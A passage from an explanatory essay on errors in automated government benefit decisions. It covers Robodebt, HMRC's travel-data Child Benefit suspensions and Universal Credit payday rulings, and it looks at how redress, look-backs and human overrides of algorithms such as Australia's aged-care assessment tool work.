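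She eventually received €197,092. The court held that the state was also liable to her children, because it could have foreseen the effect on the whole family and had given them too little consideration. It treated the case as exceptional, so other children cannot simply rely on it. Members of parliament from three parties have since asked the government about the ruling (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

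Dutch law still contains harsh thresholds. A household whose assets are slightly above the limit can lose its allowances entirely, and the authorities issued 576,000 high repayment demands in 2024, according to Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Kabinet* (2026). A program that applied these rules perfectly would issue the same demands.

### British families who seemed to have emigrated

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the United Kingdom. To find parents who had moved abroad, HMRC had the Home Office match claimants against airline passenger data and identify those who appeared to have been away for at least twelve weeks. The data had known gaps. Airlines record who intends to fly, so a parent who cancelled a trip could look like an emigrant. A parent who flew out and came home by ferry could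 too.

The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how the scheme changed after a pilot in 2024. In the pilot, experienced staff first searched payroll records for signs that the parent still had a job in Britain, which removed 13% of the matches. When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it had only temporary staff available. It judged the payroll check too difficult for them and moved it to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. The Home Office data also now covered absences over five years instead of one. Nobody had planned this change, and HMRC noticed it only after the expansion had begun. One result was that some parents came under suspicion because of absences that predated their child's birth.

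HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 families between August and October 2025. It opened 219 enquiries in the first week and 5,240 in the week beginning 20 October, more than in the first eight weeks combined. By then it had known for several days that something was wrong.

Many of the suspensions were justified. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), reported that by late July about 14,400 of the families had proved eligible and 9,300, or 39%, had not. The error rate was much higher in Northern Ireland, where 744 of the 826 suspended claimants were eligible. Many people there fly out from a local airport, return through Dublin and cross the land border, where no airline records them. The error therefore fell most heavily on people whose travel was normal for where they lived.

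Dropping the payroll check explains only part of the harm. When HMRC brought back a simpler version, it cleared 5,327 families, but about 9,000 other eligible families would not have been helped by the check. In the pilot, which kept the check, 39% of the families whose payments HMRC suspended were also eligible. Most of the remaining harm came from suspending payments before asking for evidence. Since March 2026 HMRC has given parents at least a month to reply before it stops any money, so an eligible family that is wrongly matched usually has to do some paperwork but keeps its payments.

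HMRC told the National Audit Office that no automated system had made these decisions, because staff followed guidance and suspended each payment by hand. Officials still made the same errors, since they all worked from the same passenger data and instructions, and temporary staff were in a poor position to question either.

A family with two children receives £44.95 a week in Child Benefit at 2026–27 rates, so a six-week suspension would withhold about £270. HMRC later paid the arrears but could not say how long families had waited on average. By April 2026 it had paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

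### When shared errors do less damage

The British case also shows how quickly an agency can undo a shared error. By the middle of November HMRC had automatically restored the 5,327 payments that the payroll check had cleared, and it had finished 76% of the enquiries into families who proved eligible. If all 14,400 families had two children and waited six weeks, HMRC would have withheld about £3.9 million and then paid it back. HMRC estimates that the same exercise saved £60 million, so it probably reduced the total amount of money wrongly paid or withheld. That total does not reflect the hardship of a parent who could not pay the rent in October, and it would have been lower still if HMRC had kept the payroll check.

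Shared errors can also favour claimants. In the Dutch recovery operation, officials assumed for years that the tax authority had stopped parents' benefits without warning. According to the newspaper NRC, as retold in Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton*, the authority's register of letters suggests that it had often written first, and thousands of parents may have received compensation they were not owed. One family received more than €690,000. A court has since found that the authority did not treat that family with bias, though the family's lawyer expects to appeal. Such an error costs the treasury money but leaves no family in debt, and the people who benefit have no reason to report it.

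Michigan's agency was not accurate without the program either. In the year to September 2016, after staff had taken over the reviews, administrative law judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency decisions that came before them, according to the Talent Investment Agency. The agency's overall error rate was presumably lower, because people appeal the decisions they think are wrong and often bring new facts to the hearing. But a consistent program could still have compared wages with benefits more accurately than staff did. Most of the people Michigan's program wrongly accused of fraud had been overpaid, so a version that only calculated overpayments and left the question of intent to an investigator might have avoided most of the false accusations.

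## Redress: from single appeals to reopening every case

An ordinary appeal starts with the person who lost money. She writes to the agency within a time limit, and an official who had no part in the decision reviews it. If that fails, she can go to a tribunal, which in many countries hears new evidence and can replace the agency's decision with its own. Above the tribunal, a court usually considers only points of law. If she wins, the agency recalculates her claim and pays her.

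A single appeal is a good remedy for scattered error, such as a misread payslip. If the program in the invented wage office averages irregular wages, a claimant who appeals also gets her 200, but the program keeps averaging everyone else's wages, including hers the next time she claims.

### What one successful appeal is worth to others

Suppose the program has underpaid 1,000 people by 200 each, and 3% of them appeal and win. The agency pays out 6,000 and keeps 194,000. The same would happen with 1,000 unrelated mistakes, but thirty rulings on unrelated mistakes would not help the other 970 people. When the error is shared, the first ruling against the program explains why all the other decisions are wrong. Such a ruling is almost certain, since the chance that none of the 1,000 people appeals and wins is 0.97^1000, or practically zero. A shared error should therefore be much easier to correct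 than a thousand separate ones, as long as someone at the agency reads the ruling, accepts it and applies it to the other cases.

When one claimant wins an appeal, often nobody has to reopen the other cases. As the Carer's Allowance disputes showed, an agency can pay that claimant, keep applying its own interpretation to everyone else, and avoid a further appeal that might settle the question against it.

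### Robodebt: a year's pay divided by 26

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The law set benefits according to a person's income in each fortnight, which claimants reported every two weeks. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through Centrelink, used yearly pay totals from the tax office to look for people who had reported too little. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the system spread a person's pay for the year evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported for each one. Where the average was higher, the system asked the person to prove that the report was right. If the person provided no proof, it demanded repayment of any benefit that someone with the average income would not have received.

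This could create a debt that was never owed. Suppose, as a simplified rule, that the benefit falls by half of any earnings above A$100 in a fortnight. A woman earns A$1,300 a fortnight for ten fortnights, loses her job, and claims the benefit for the other sixteen fortnights of the year, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Her pay for the year is A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight.

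| | What happened | What the system assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each of the ten working fortnights | $1,300 | $500 |
| Earnings in each of the sixteen benefit fortnights | $0 | $500 |
| Reduction in each benefit payment | $0 | $200 |
| Overpayment for the year | $0 | $3,200 |

*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), which approved the first settlement with the scheme's victims, describes the system as spreading income over the period of employment. An accurate finishing date in the tax data would therefore have protected this woman, but not someone whose shifts varied within one job. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the public inquiry into the scheme, points out on Austaxpolicy that averaging worked particularly badly for students because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

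The letters asked people to explain differences that were sometimes years old, since the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year. Many found it very hard to get payslips from former employers. So whether a person ended up with a false debt depended partly on whether she had kept her papers and whether the letter had reached her.

Australia's federal government (the Commonwealth) unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people in this way. It recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly $2,000 each, partly by taking tax refunds and money from bank accounts.

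### Advice and rulings before 2019

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the law and policy on benefits, had warned against averaging before the scheme began. Its lawyers advised in late 2014 that the statute was based on a person's actual fortnightly income, and its policy staff added that an averaged debt might be wrong. In February 2015 officials told the two ministers concerned that the plan would need a change in the law. The proposal that a cabinet committee approved the next month did not mention averaging and stated that the method of calculating overpayments would stay the same.

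The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services staff while the two departments prepared that proposal. It also found that a senior official at Social Services had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017 and concluded it was operating within the law. The Commission cleared four other people, including the former minister for social services, of corrupt conduct. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution because it did not have enough evidence admissible in a criminal court.

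Claimants were meanwhile winning their appeals. By 30 May 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed the decisions of federal departments, had rejected averaging in about 29 cases. The Commonwealth neither heeded these decisions nor appealed so that a court could settle the question, and Murphy observes that doing either could have spared a great many people hardship. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the finding of the public inquiry, a Royal Commission, that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". The tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions, but an appeal to its second tier would have made the cases public. By not appealing, the government avoided the bad publicity of people learning how many such decisions there were.

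The official who ran the department's internal reviews, the stage before the tribunal, told the inquiry she had never read a key 2017 ruling against the scheme, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Her staff could therefore keep confirming debts that the tribunal would have cancelled.

A chapter in Bednarz and Zalnieriute's *Automated States* (2023) estimates that external tribunals corrected only 0.05% of robodebts, or one in 2,000. It blames this kind of failure on a government that "gamed" the system of review, and notes that only people with the resources to pursue a complaint reached a tribunal. If a tenth of those affected had appealed, the department would have had to pay far more people and might have abandoned averaging because of the expense. But the tribunal had already given it the legal reasons to do so after a few dozen cases.

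### The test case of 2019

Deanna Amato received a student benefit in 2012. She learned that she supposedly owed money for it in January 2019, when the government took her entire tax refund of $1,709.87 (Carney 2019). Terry Carney, a law professor, had decided some of the 2017 tribunal cases. Centrelink had been writing to an old address. According to Victoria Legal Aid, it had replaced the income she reported with averaged tax data, calculated a debt of $2,754, and added a penalty when she did not reply.

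InnovationAus reports that Centrelink cancelled Amato's debt in September 2019, as the Federal Court hearing approached. An agency that cancels the debt of everyone who sues may never face a ruling on its method, because each claimant then has less reason to continue. Amato's lawyers continued anyway. That month the Solicitor-General, the government's chief legal adviser on such questions, told the government that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. The government conceded in the week before the hearing.

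On 27 November the court declared, with the government's agreement, that Amato's debt was invalid. She got her tax refund back, with $92 in interest. The orders covered only her debt, but every other averaged debt had the same defect, and the government stopped raising debts from averages alone. Much the same legal argument had succeeded before the tribunal more than two years earlier, but this time a public court was about to rule on it.

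### Refunds and two settlements

In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund everything it had collected on debts based wholly or partly on averaging. From July it wrote to the people affected, began paying them, and reduced the unpaid debts to zero. It did not first check whether each person owed anything under a correct calculation. By the time it settled the class action that November, it had refunded $707.9 million of the $751 million.

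In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint, and the outcome binds all those who do not opt out. The law firm Gordon Legal had begun this one eight days before Amato's case ended, agreeing to earn nothing if it lost. Murphy doubted that anyone could have brought the case without such an agreement. The group eventually included about 648,000 people, more than had averaged debts, because it covered everyone who had received one of the system's letters and then a debt.

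In June 2021 Murphy approved the first settlement, of $112 million including legal costs. Most of the wrongly collected money had already been refunded, so the settlement mainly compensated people for the time they had been without it. About 394,000 people were to share the settlement, or less than $300 each.

Another 202,000 or so received nothing and lost their right to sue over the same matter. The department had calculated most of their debts from payslips and bank statements that they had sent in reply to its letters. Murphy thought their claims would probably have failed, because the mistake had prompted the letters but was not part of the final calculations. Anyone trying to repair a shared error has to separate the people whom the system charged wrongly from the others it contacted, either file by file or from good records.

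In 2021, Murphy also saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission, which began work in August 2022, published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the group asked for permission to appeal against the settlement. After mediation in July 2025, the government agreed to a second settlement.

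Beach (2026) approved the Robodebt settlement on 23 June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The government is to pay up to $548.5 million on top of the earlier $112 million, including $475 million in compensation, $13.5 million for legal costs and up to $60 million for running the payment scheme. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost of Robodebt to the government at more than $2.4 billion. The package of measures that included Robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years.

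The claimants added a claim of misfeasance in public office to obtain the second settlement. Misfeasance requires, among other things, that an official knew an act was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was. A refund requires only that the debt was invalid. Murphy had considered the negligence claim weak because he doubted that the government owed the claimants a duty of care. An Australian agency that made the same mistake honestly might therefore owe people little more than a refund and some interest, even if many of them had lost their savings or fallen ill.

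Under the new scheme, people from whom the government collected an averaged debt can choose a fixed $1,750 without proving any loss. Those who paid nothing, or who paid no more than they actually owed, can get $1,000 if they show the demand harmed them. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment, with limits of $20,000 for distress resulting from financial loss or physical harm and $50,000 for psychiatric injury. Close relatives and partners of people whose deaths were partly due to a robodebt can claim for any resulting psychiatric illness.

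Because the same mistake harmed people differently, the redress scheme has had to go back to deciding cases one at a time. Its administrators expect to finish the individual assessments in July 2028, thirteen years after Robodebt began. Their costs are capped at $60 million, or $480 for each of the roughly 125,000 people who have registered.

Registration was an obstacle. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned that people who did not register by 6 March 2026 could not claim compensation, though the court later accepted some late applicants. The 125,000 are fewer than a third of the 433,000 people with averaged debts. One objector told the court that many of those affected were vulnerable and unlikely to realise they had to sign up, since the 2021 settlement had not required it. Any leftover compensation goes back to the government.

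### The Royal Commission's recommendations

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) makes several proposals to keep the tribunal's decisions from being overlooked. It recommends that Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, have a system for identifying first-tier cases that raise important legal issues and bringing them to senior officials. It also recommends that the tribunal's replacement publish first-tier social security decisions that contain significant conclusions of law, and that the department's lawyers learn to pay due regard to the tribunal.

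The report recommends that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body with power to monitor and audit them. It also recommends that agencies that automate decisions explain the process in plain language on their websites, publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and give people a clear path to review. The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, some only in principle.

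Publishing the rules would probably have helped, because a lawyer who saw the division by 26 could have objected without waiting for a client. A clear path to review seems less useful against this kind of error. Robodebt letters told people about their right to a review, and the tribunal mostly did its job for those who reached it. None of the recommendations would require an agency that loses one case to reopen the others it decided the same way.

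### Two paydays in one month

A court ruled against the rule that the software applied in Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age. The department calculates each monthly payment from a person's earnings in an assessment period, a month that starts on the same date each time. For parents and some others, it ignores earnings up to a fixed amount, the work allowance, and then reduces the benefit by a percentage of the rest. The system takes the earnings automatically from employers' reports to the tax authority.

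This caused trouble for people paid close to the end of their assessment period. If payday was a Sunday, the employer paid them on the Friday, so two salaries could fall in one period and none in the next. Suppose the work allowance is £300, the benefit falls by 63p for each pound earned above it, and the salary is £1,000. With one salary in each period, the reduction is £441 a month, or £882 over two months. With both in the first period, it is 63% of £1,700, or £1,071. The claimant loses £189 because she has no earnings in the second month to set the allowance against. Her income also changes sharply from one month to the next.

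Four working single mothers challenged the department. In January 2019 the High Court ruled that the department had misread its regulations. The Court of Appeal disagreed in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson* (2020), holding that the department had read them correctly, but the women still won. In the leading judgment, Lady Justice Rose held that it was irrational for the minister not to make an exception for them. Irrationality is very hard to prove in English law, because the decision must be one that no reasonable minister could have made.

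The department argued mainly that Universal Credit relied on fixed periods and automatic data to handle millions of claims, and that an exception would cost money to build and complicate the program. The court accepted that ministers had to draw lines and that changing the software would cost money. But it reasoned that the group was easy to define and that the problem would recur for as long as its members kept the same paydays. The problem also gave them a reason to avoid certain jobs, in a benefit meant to encourage work. New regulations in November 2020 let the department move one of the two salaries into a different period.

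The cost argument is stronger than it may seem. A caseworker who noticed the double payday could have counted one salary in the following month in a few minutes. In software, someone has to specify, build and test the exception, which costs about the same whether it helps fifty people or fifty thousand. Agencies will therefore tend to have a respectable reason not to make exceptions for small groups, and judges do not always reject it. In 2021 the same court ruled against Sharon Pantellerisco, a carer whose benefits were capped unless her monthly earnings reached the equivalent of sixteen hours a week at the minimum wage. She worked exactly those hours, but her employer paid her every four weeks, and four weeks' pay is less than a month's. She met the threshold only in the one month of the year that had two paydays. The court did not consider it irrational to leave the rule as it was.

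A court ruling against the code can help every future claimant at once, even though most of them will never hear of the case. The orders in Amato's case, the later declarations for the whole group, and *Johnson* all had this effect.

### Income apportionment and the statute of 2025

Centrelink had also been making a smaller, much older mistake of the same type as Robodebt. Until December 2020, the law counted wages in the fortnight in which a person earned them. Employers' pay periods often straddled two Centrelink fortnights, and when they did, the department spread the pay evenly over the days it covered, a practice called income apportionment. In 2023 the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the practice had been unlawful and that the department had used it since at least 2003.

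An example with the same simplified rule suggests that the sums are less alarming than in Robodebt. A woman's $700 payslip covers two weeks that fall in different Centrelink fortnights, and she did all the work in the first week. Her benefit should fall by $300 in the first fortnight and by nothing in the second. Apportionment assigns $350 to each fortnight, so her benefit falls by $125 twice and she gains $50 overall. If she claimed only in the second fortnight, however, she loses $125. Errors of this kind favour some people and harm others, and the same person can gain from one payslip and lose from the next.

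To calculate correct figures, the department would need to know which shifts each person worked on which days, in some cases twenty years ago, but Australian employers only have to keep pay records for seven years. The government therefore asked parliament to legislate, and a 2025 Act made apportionment valid for past decisions. It also set up payments of up to $600 for people whose debts the practice had affected.

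A statute like this spares people new demands where a correct calculation would have shown that they owed more, and it avoids a search for records that no longer exist. But it also takes away overcharged people's right to have the law of the time applied to them, and the payment may not match their loss. The government that made the mistake also proposed the law that excused it. Someone who lost several thousand dollars through apportionment and still had every payslip did worse under the Act than she might have before a tribunal.

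### Finding and paying everyone affected

In a look-back, an agency finds and re-decides all past cases affected by an error. Rerunning old claims through a corrected program works only if the necessary facts were recorded. In the invented office, the averaging program had asked only for total wages and the number of weeks. After the correction, the office could list everyone whose wages had been averaged, but it could not tell who had been paid too little, or by how much.

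Suppose it averaged wages in 10,000 old claims, of which 1,000 were 200 too low, and that checking one claim against payslips costs 40.

| Remedy | Cost to the agency | What each underpaid person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Check every claim and pay what it owes | 600,000 | 200, if payslips survive |
| Pay 200 on every claim | 2,000,000 | 200 |
| Pay 20 on every claim | 200,000 | 20 |
| Correct future claims only | 0 | 0 |

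The Robodebt refunds resemble the second row, because the government repaid averaged debts even to people who had been overpaid. In court it had argued that several of the lead claimants did owe money. The payments for income apportionment are closer to the third row. The approach in the first row is the most accurate, but it needs staff and time, and the staff can make scattered errors of their own. Britain's reassessment of Carer's Allowance debts partly follows this approach, though the department already holds most of the earnings data.

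Redress also depends on how the agency reaches people. The 2021 Robodebt settlement paid people whose bank details the government already held, after an accounting firm had verified how the government had sorted them. This method is quick, but it doesn't work for people whose details are missing or out of date. Requiring people to apply avoids paying the wrong person, but it misses those who have moved, died or stopped opening official letters.

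The last row shows what happens when nobody has a legal duty to correct past decisions. In Britain, section 27 of the Social Security Act 1998 generally prevents such correction. If a court or the higher tribunal finds in one person's case that the department misread the law, other claimants normally benefit only from the date of that ruling. The rule protects the budget against large and unexpected arrears. When an error affects many claimants, it also means that each month the department can delay the ruling reduces what it owes them for the past. A claimant who brought her own appeal in time can still recover the whole amount.

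Agencies sometimes repay voluntarily, as New Zealand's ministry did with the Winter Energy Payment, though without compensation. The Carer's Allowance reassessment also followed a ministerial decision after an independent review. In Australia, the refunds came while a class action for the same money was before the court. Where neither a minister nor a lawsuit intervenes, correcting the program will fix future decisions but leave past ones unchanged.

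## Whether officials may overrule the system

An override is an official's power to replace the system's result while the case is still with them. It requires both legal permission and software that will accept a different answer. An appeal, by contrast, starts after the decision and depends on the claimant.

A 2022 change in Australian law gave officials at Services Australia more discretion over whether to cut off a job seeker's payment. Nobody updated the largely automated system that enforced job seekers' obligations, so it wrongly froze payments for more than two years, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* mentions 45 people whose payments the system cancelled automatically.

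### Correcting a case and exposing a fault

Suppose the invented wage office keeps its averaging program but lets an official check each result. An official with the payslips of the woman with irregular wages sees that she earned nothing in four weeks and raises her payment for each of them from 250 to 300, so she gets the missing 200 without appealing. If the official also records why, and forty colleagues record the same reason, head office has evidence that the formula is wrong. A programmer can then correct it for everyone, including claimants whose officials noticed nothing.

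But officials will also override results that were right, out of sympathy, prejudice or a misreading of their own. Claimants with the same facts may again receive different amounts. Whether the total number of errors falls depends on how well officials distinguish wrong results from right ones. Let e be the share of the program's results that are wrong, h the chance that an official overrides a wrong result, and a the chance that he overrides a right one. Suppose that overriding a wrong result always corrects it and overriding a right one always spoils it. The error rate is then e(1 − h) + (1 − e)a, which is lower than e only if

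h/a > (1 − e)/e.

The more accurate the program, the harder it is for officials to reduce errors by overriding it. If it is wrong in 10% of cases, they have to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong result as a right one. If it is wrong in 2%, they have to be more than 49 times as likely.

Overrides can be useful evidence even when they barely reduce the number of errors. Suppose a program decides 10,000 claims, getting all 200 claims with irregular wages wrong and the rest right. Officials override half of the wrong results and 1% of the 9,800 right ones. They correct 100 claims and introduce 98 new errors, leaving 198 claims wrong. But they have overridden 50% of the claims with irregular wages and only 1% of the others, so sorting the overrides by type of claim would show which claims to check for a fault in the program.

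If the officials mostly trust the program and override only 5% of its wrong results, they correct ten claims and spoil 98 correct ones, which leaves 288 wrong. The ten overrides are still five times as many as the 1% rate would produce among 200 claims, though a busy manager could easily miss them. If every official has learned the same wrong reading as the program's designer, as most Norwegian caseworkers had learned NAV's, h is zero and no overrides reveal the error.

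### How well officials correct a system

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020) studied staff who answer a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and decide which reports the county should investigate. A tool used public records to estimate the risk to the child and showed staff a score from 1 to 20. A technical fault made some scores wrong. The researchers recalculated them and compared staff decisions in cases with correct and incorrect scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when it showed a wrong score, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

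This is good evidence that people can catch a faulty system without being told it is faulty. It doesn't show that the children were safer, because the staff's decisions were compared with the score the tool should have displayed. The staff also had the caller's account and other information about the family, so they could sometimes see that a score did not fit. But an official who doesn't know that wages count toward the week in which they were earned could read every payslip and not notice that averaging them is wrong.

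American bail judges did much worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied performed worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. In the formula above, a judge who overrides at random has h equal to a, and so reduces errors only if the algorithm is wrong more than half the time. The other 10% beat the algorithm. They seemed to use relevant information that it lacked more, and to react less to striking events. An agency that gives everyone the same power to override will therefore probably get very uneven results.

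Officials may also fail to override when they should. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested this in three Dutch experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more inclined to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. That is reassuring about people's attitudes, but an experiment leaves out much of what makes officials defer at work, such as targets, supervisors and training. Even when officials disagree with the system, somebody has to look for patterns in their disagreements. Dutch probation staff regularly departed from their risk tool, but nobody used those disagreements to find the swapped formulas.

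In *What if the computer is wrong*, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, drew a similar lesson from one man's dealings with the visa authorities. He urged agencies to accept that an automated result might be wrong and to be ready to check it when someone raises a serious question.

### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

Support at Home, the Australian programme that pays for care that helps older people keep living at home, began on 1 November 2025. A trained assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire about physical, mental and social needs. The IAT includes 11 clinically validated instruments, such as tests of memory and mobility, which the assessor uses as needed.

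An algorithm then applies fixed rules to the answers. According to documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law, the rules take into account what the person can do, how well existing help meets their needs, and "compounding factors" that make the case more complex than similar ones. The result is one of eight levels of ongoing funding, a place in a separate home support programme, or no ongoing help. A second algorithm sets the person's priority in the queue.

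According to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, funding levels run from about A$10,700 to A$78,100 a year, and an error of one level raises or lowers a person's funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000. The article argues that the designers should have checked which services people with different needs received and whether those services worked. Instead, experts estimated how much support each set of answers called for, and there is no public evidence that anyone tested those estimates against results.

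### How the override was removed

The department built the algorithm on 22,002 assessments from a trial that began in April 2023. It hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data, mainly to consider whether they could support a classification that ran alongside human funding decisions. The consultants thought it prudent to run such a system for a time without letting it affect funding, and said that whether it could replace the human decision-maker was outside their scope. Fewer than 3% of the people in the trial had completed some of the instruments, including the depression scale, probably because most did not meet the criteria.

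Assessors had been led to expect that they could use their clinical judgment to override the algorithm, according to the trade publication HelloCare (2026). A Senate inquiry heard in April 2026 that the government had decided before the 2024–25 budget to remove this override, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. On 31 October 2025, the day before the programme began, the department issued a new manual and prepared to telephone the assessors' employers. In the manual, it told assessors not to use the override to move anyone between ongoing levels, for example from 3 to 4. They could still use it to recommend residential care or short-term help, such as care at the end of life.

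The department's reason was its legal advice that the Aged Care Rules, which set out the criteria for each level, left officials no room to approve a different level. The software still had an override function, but assessors could not legally use it for ongoing care, the reverse of the job seekers' case.

Anyone who used the override had to enter a reason, and the department planned to monitor these entries. The reasons could show which rules assessors thought were wrong, but the department's notes describe the monitoring as a way to deal with organisations whose overrides did not follow the guidance. In the same notes, the department separately promises to review the algorithm's results and welcome feedback.

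### The case for consistency

The department makes a serious argument that funding is limited and that people with similar needs should get similar amounts. At the end of June 2026, more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages and over 106,000 were waiting for their approved level of help, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. An assessor who raises one client's level out of sympathy may lengthen someone else's wait. The New York asylum judges showed how widely professionals' decisions can differ when each follows their own view of a case.

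The Ombudsman later found that the department had not checked that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. That weakens the case for letting assessors override the algorithm, but it also casts doubt on the answers they enter.

Consistent rules are fair only if they measure need correctly for every group. People with motor neurone disease, which progressively paralyses the body, can deteriorate within months. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the tool repeatedly failed to recognise how urgent their cases were, and that the government gave them a priority route on 3 June 2026. An assessor with the power to overrule the tool could have dealt with each case on the day of the interview. The new route covers only that diagnosis, so people with other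 fast-moving illnesses may still have the same problem.

### Requests for review

An applicant who disagrees with a level has 28 days to ask the department to review it. People made 989 such requests in the first five months, or about 200 a month, according to David Batt's *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page by an opposition member of parliament that cites department officials. Under the old system, people made 170 requests in all of 2024–25, or about 14 a month.

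By early June the department had finished with 606 of the 989 requests. Reviewers upheld the decision in 92 cases and changed or cancelled it in 132, applicants withdrew 215 requests, and another 102 had no legal standing. These figures come from Liao's article. The four outcomes add up to 541, which leaves 65 of the finished requests unexplained.

Reviewers changed 132 of the 224 decisions that they either upheld or altered, or 59%. This is not the algorithm's error rate, because people ask for a review when they think a decision is wrong, and a changed result may reflect a badly recorded answer or new facts as well as a faulty rule. The requests do show that something about the new arrangement troubled many more people than before. Sorting the changed decisions by cause would help an agency see which part of the arrangement needs repair.

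### The Ombudsman's report and the government's answer

The Ombudsman began investigating in April 2026 and published his report on 26 October. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and wrote that the department may still not understand the legal framework it had created, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. The department cited trials and consultations in its defence, but these had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The French site Socialmag adds that the department made too little use of complaints to find faults.

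Anderson did not measure the tool's clinical accuracy or establish how often people received a wrong result. His criticisms concern the law, the design and the checks. They are strong reasons to commission a clinical evaluation, which he recommended, but they do not show whether assessors would do better than the algorithm.

He called the tool a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that it was not one, because outside experts could examine it. Each was partly right, because the algorithm consists of rules and equations that an expert could check, but the published Rules left out the equations for the compounding factors. The department released information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman thought it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use that information to reproduce a result.

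One of Anderson's ten recommendations was legislation to let the officials who approve assessments substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department gave the noncommittal response that it "noted" this, and pointed to a narrower process for referring complex cases. Assessors in that process can change what goes into the system, but according to Liao, the algorithm still determines the funding.

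The Senate had already passed an opposition bill to restore the override, which the governing Labor Party opposed, according to Egan (2026) in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*. The bill had apparently not become law by late November, when a Senate committee again asked the government to change the law so that clinicians could override the algorithms. The committee's interim report made 19 recommendations, and senators argued that the tools often underestimate need. Their view was based on evidence to an inquiry and, like the Ombudsman's, is not a measured error rate.

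The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, and plans to publish it in the first half of that year. If the new route takes only rare cases, it will help the people in those cases but reveal little about a rule that gets thousands of ordinary cases slightly wrong.

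### Designs that keep the signal

How much an agency learns from its officials' disagreements depends on what it lets them do and what it records.

| Design | What happens to the case | What head office can learn |
|---|---|---|
| No override | A wrong result stands unless the claimant appeals | Only what appeals and complaints show |
| Override without a reason | The official corrects or spoils it | How often officials disagree |
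| Override with a reason, counted by rule | The official corrects or spoils it | Which rule officials dispute |
| Referral to a second official | Correction takes longer, but fewer right results are spoiled | Which rule officials dispute, if someone counts the referrals |

An assessor's reason for an override is useful only if it is specific. The designer can learn almost nothing from "clinical judgment" in a drop-down box, whereas "needs will increase within three months" points to a question the tool does not handle properly. Somebody also has to compare the number of overrides with the number of cases under each rule, since forty overrides may be many for one rule and few for another. That person needs the authority to have the code changed, and should not be the manager who marks assessors down for departing from guidance. Assessors who expect a reprimand will stop recording disagreement,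 and the drop in overrides will make the system appear to be improving.

To evaluate the overrides, an agency can have a second official decide a random sample of cases without seeing the system's result or the first official's. The sample should include cases nobody overrode, because those are the only cases in which an official may have deferred to a wrong result. The second official needs to work from the statute, for the same reason an auditor does. The agency can use the sample to estimate h and a and decide whether to keep the override, restrict it to the officials who use it well, or replace it with referrals.

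Allowing officials to change the answers but not the result creates a different problem. An assessor who is sure that a client needs level 5 may be tempted to exaggerate her frailty until the algorithm assigns it. The client gets the right funding, but the records make the algorithm look accurate and the client look frailer than she is. Anyone who later uses those records to improve the rules will be working from false data. It would be safer to let the assessor record the true answers, the algorithm's level and the level she would choose, even if the law allows only the algorithm's to take effect.

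Publishing the counts would let people outside the agency look for patterns too. A charity for people with motor neurone disease, for example, could notice that assessors dispute the result far more often for one diagnosis than for others, without seeing individual files.

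## Why separately written programs fail on the same cases

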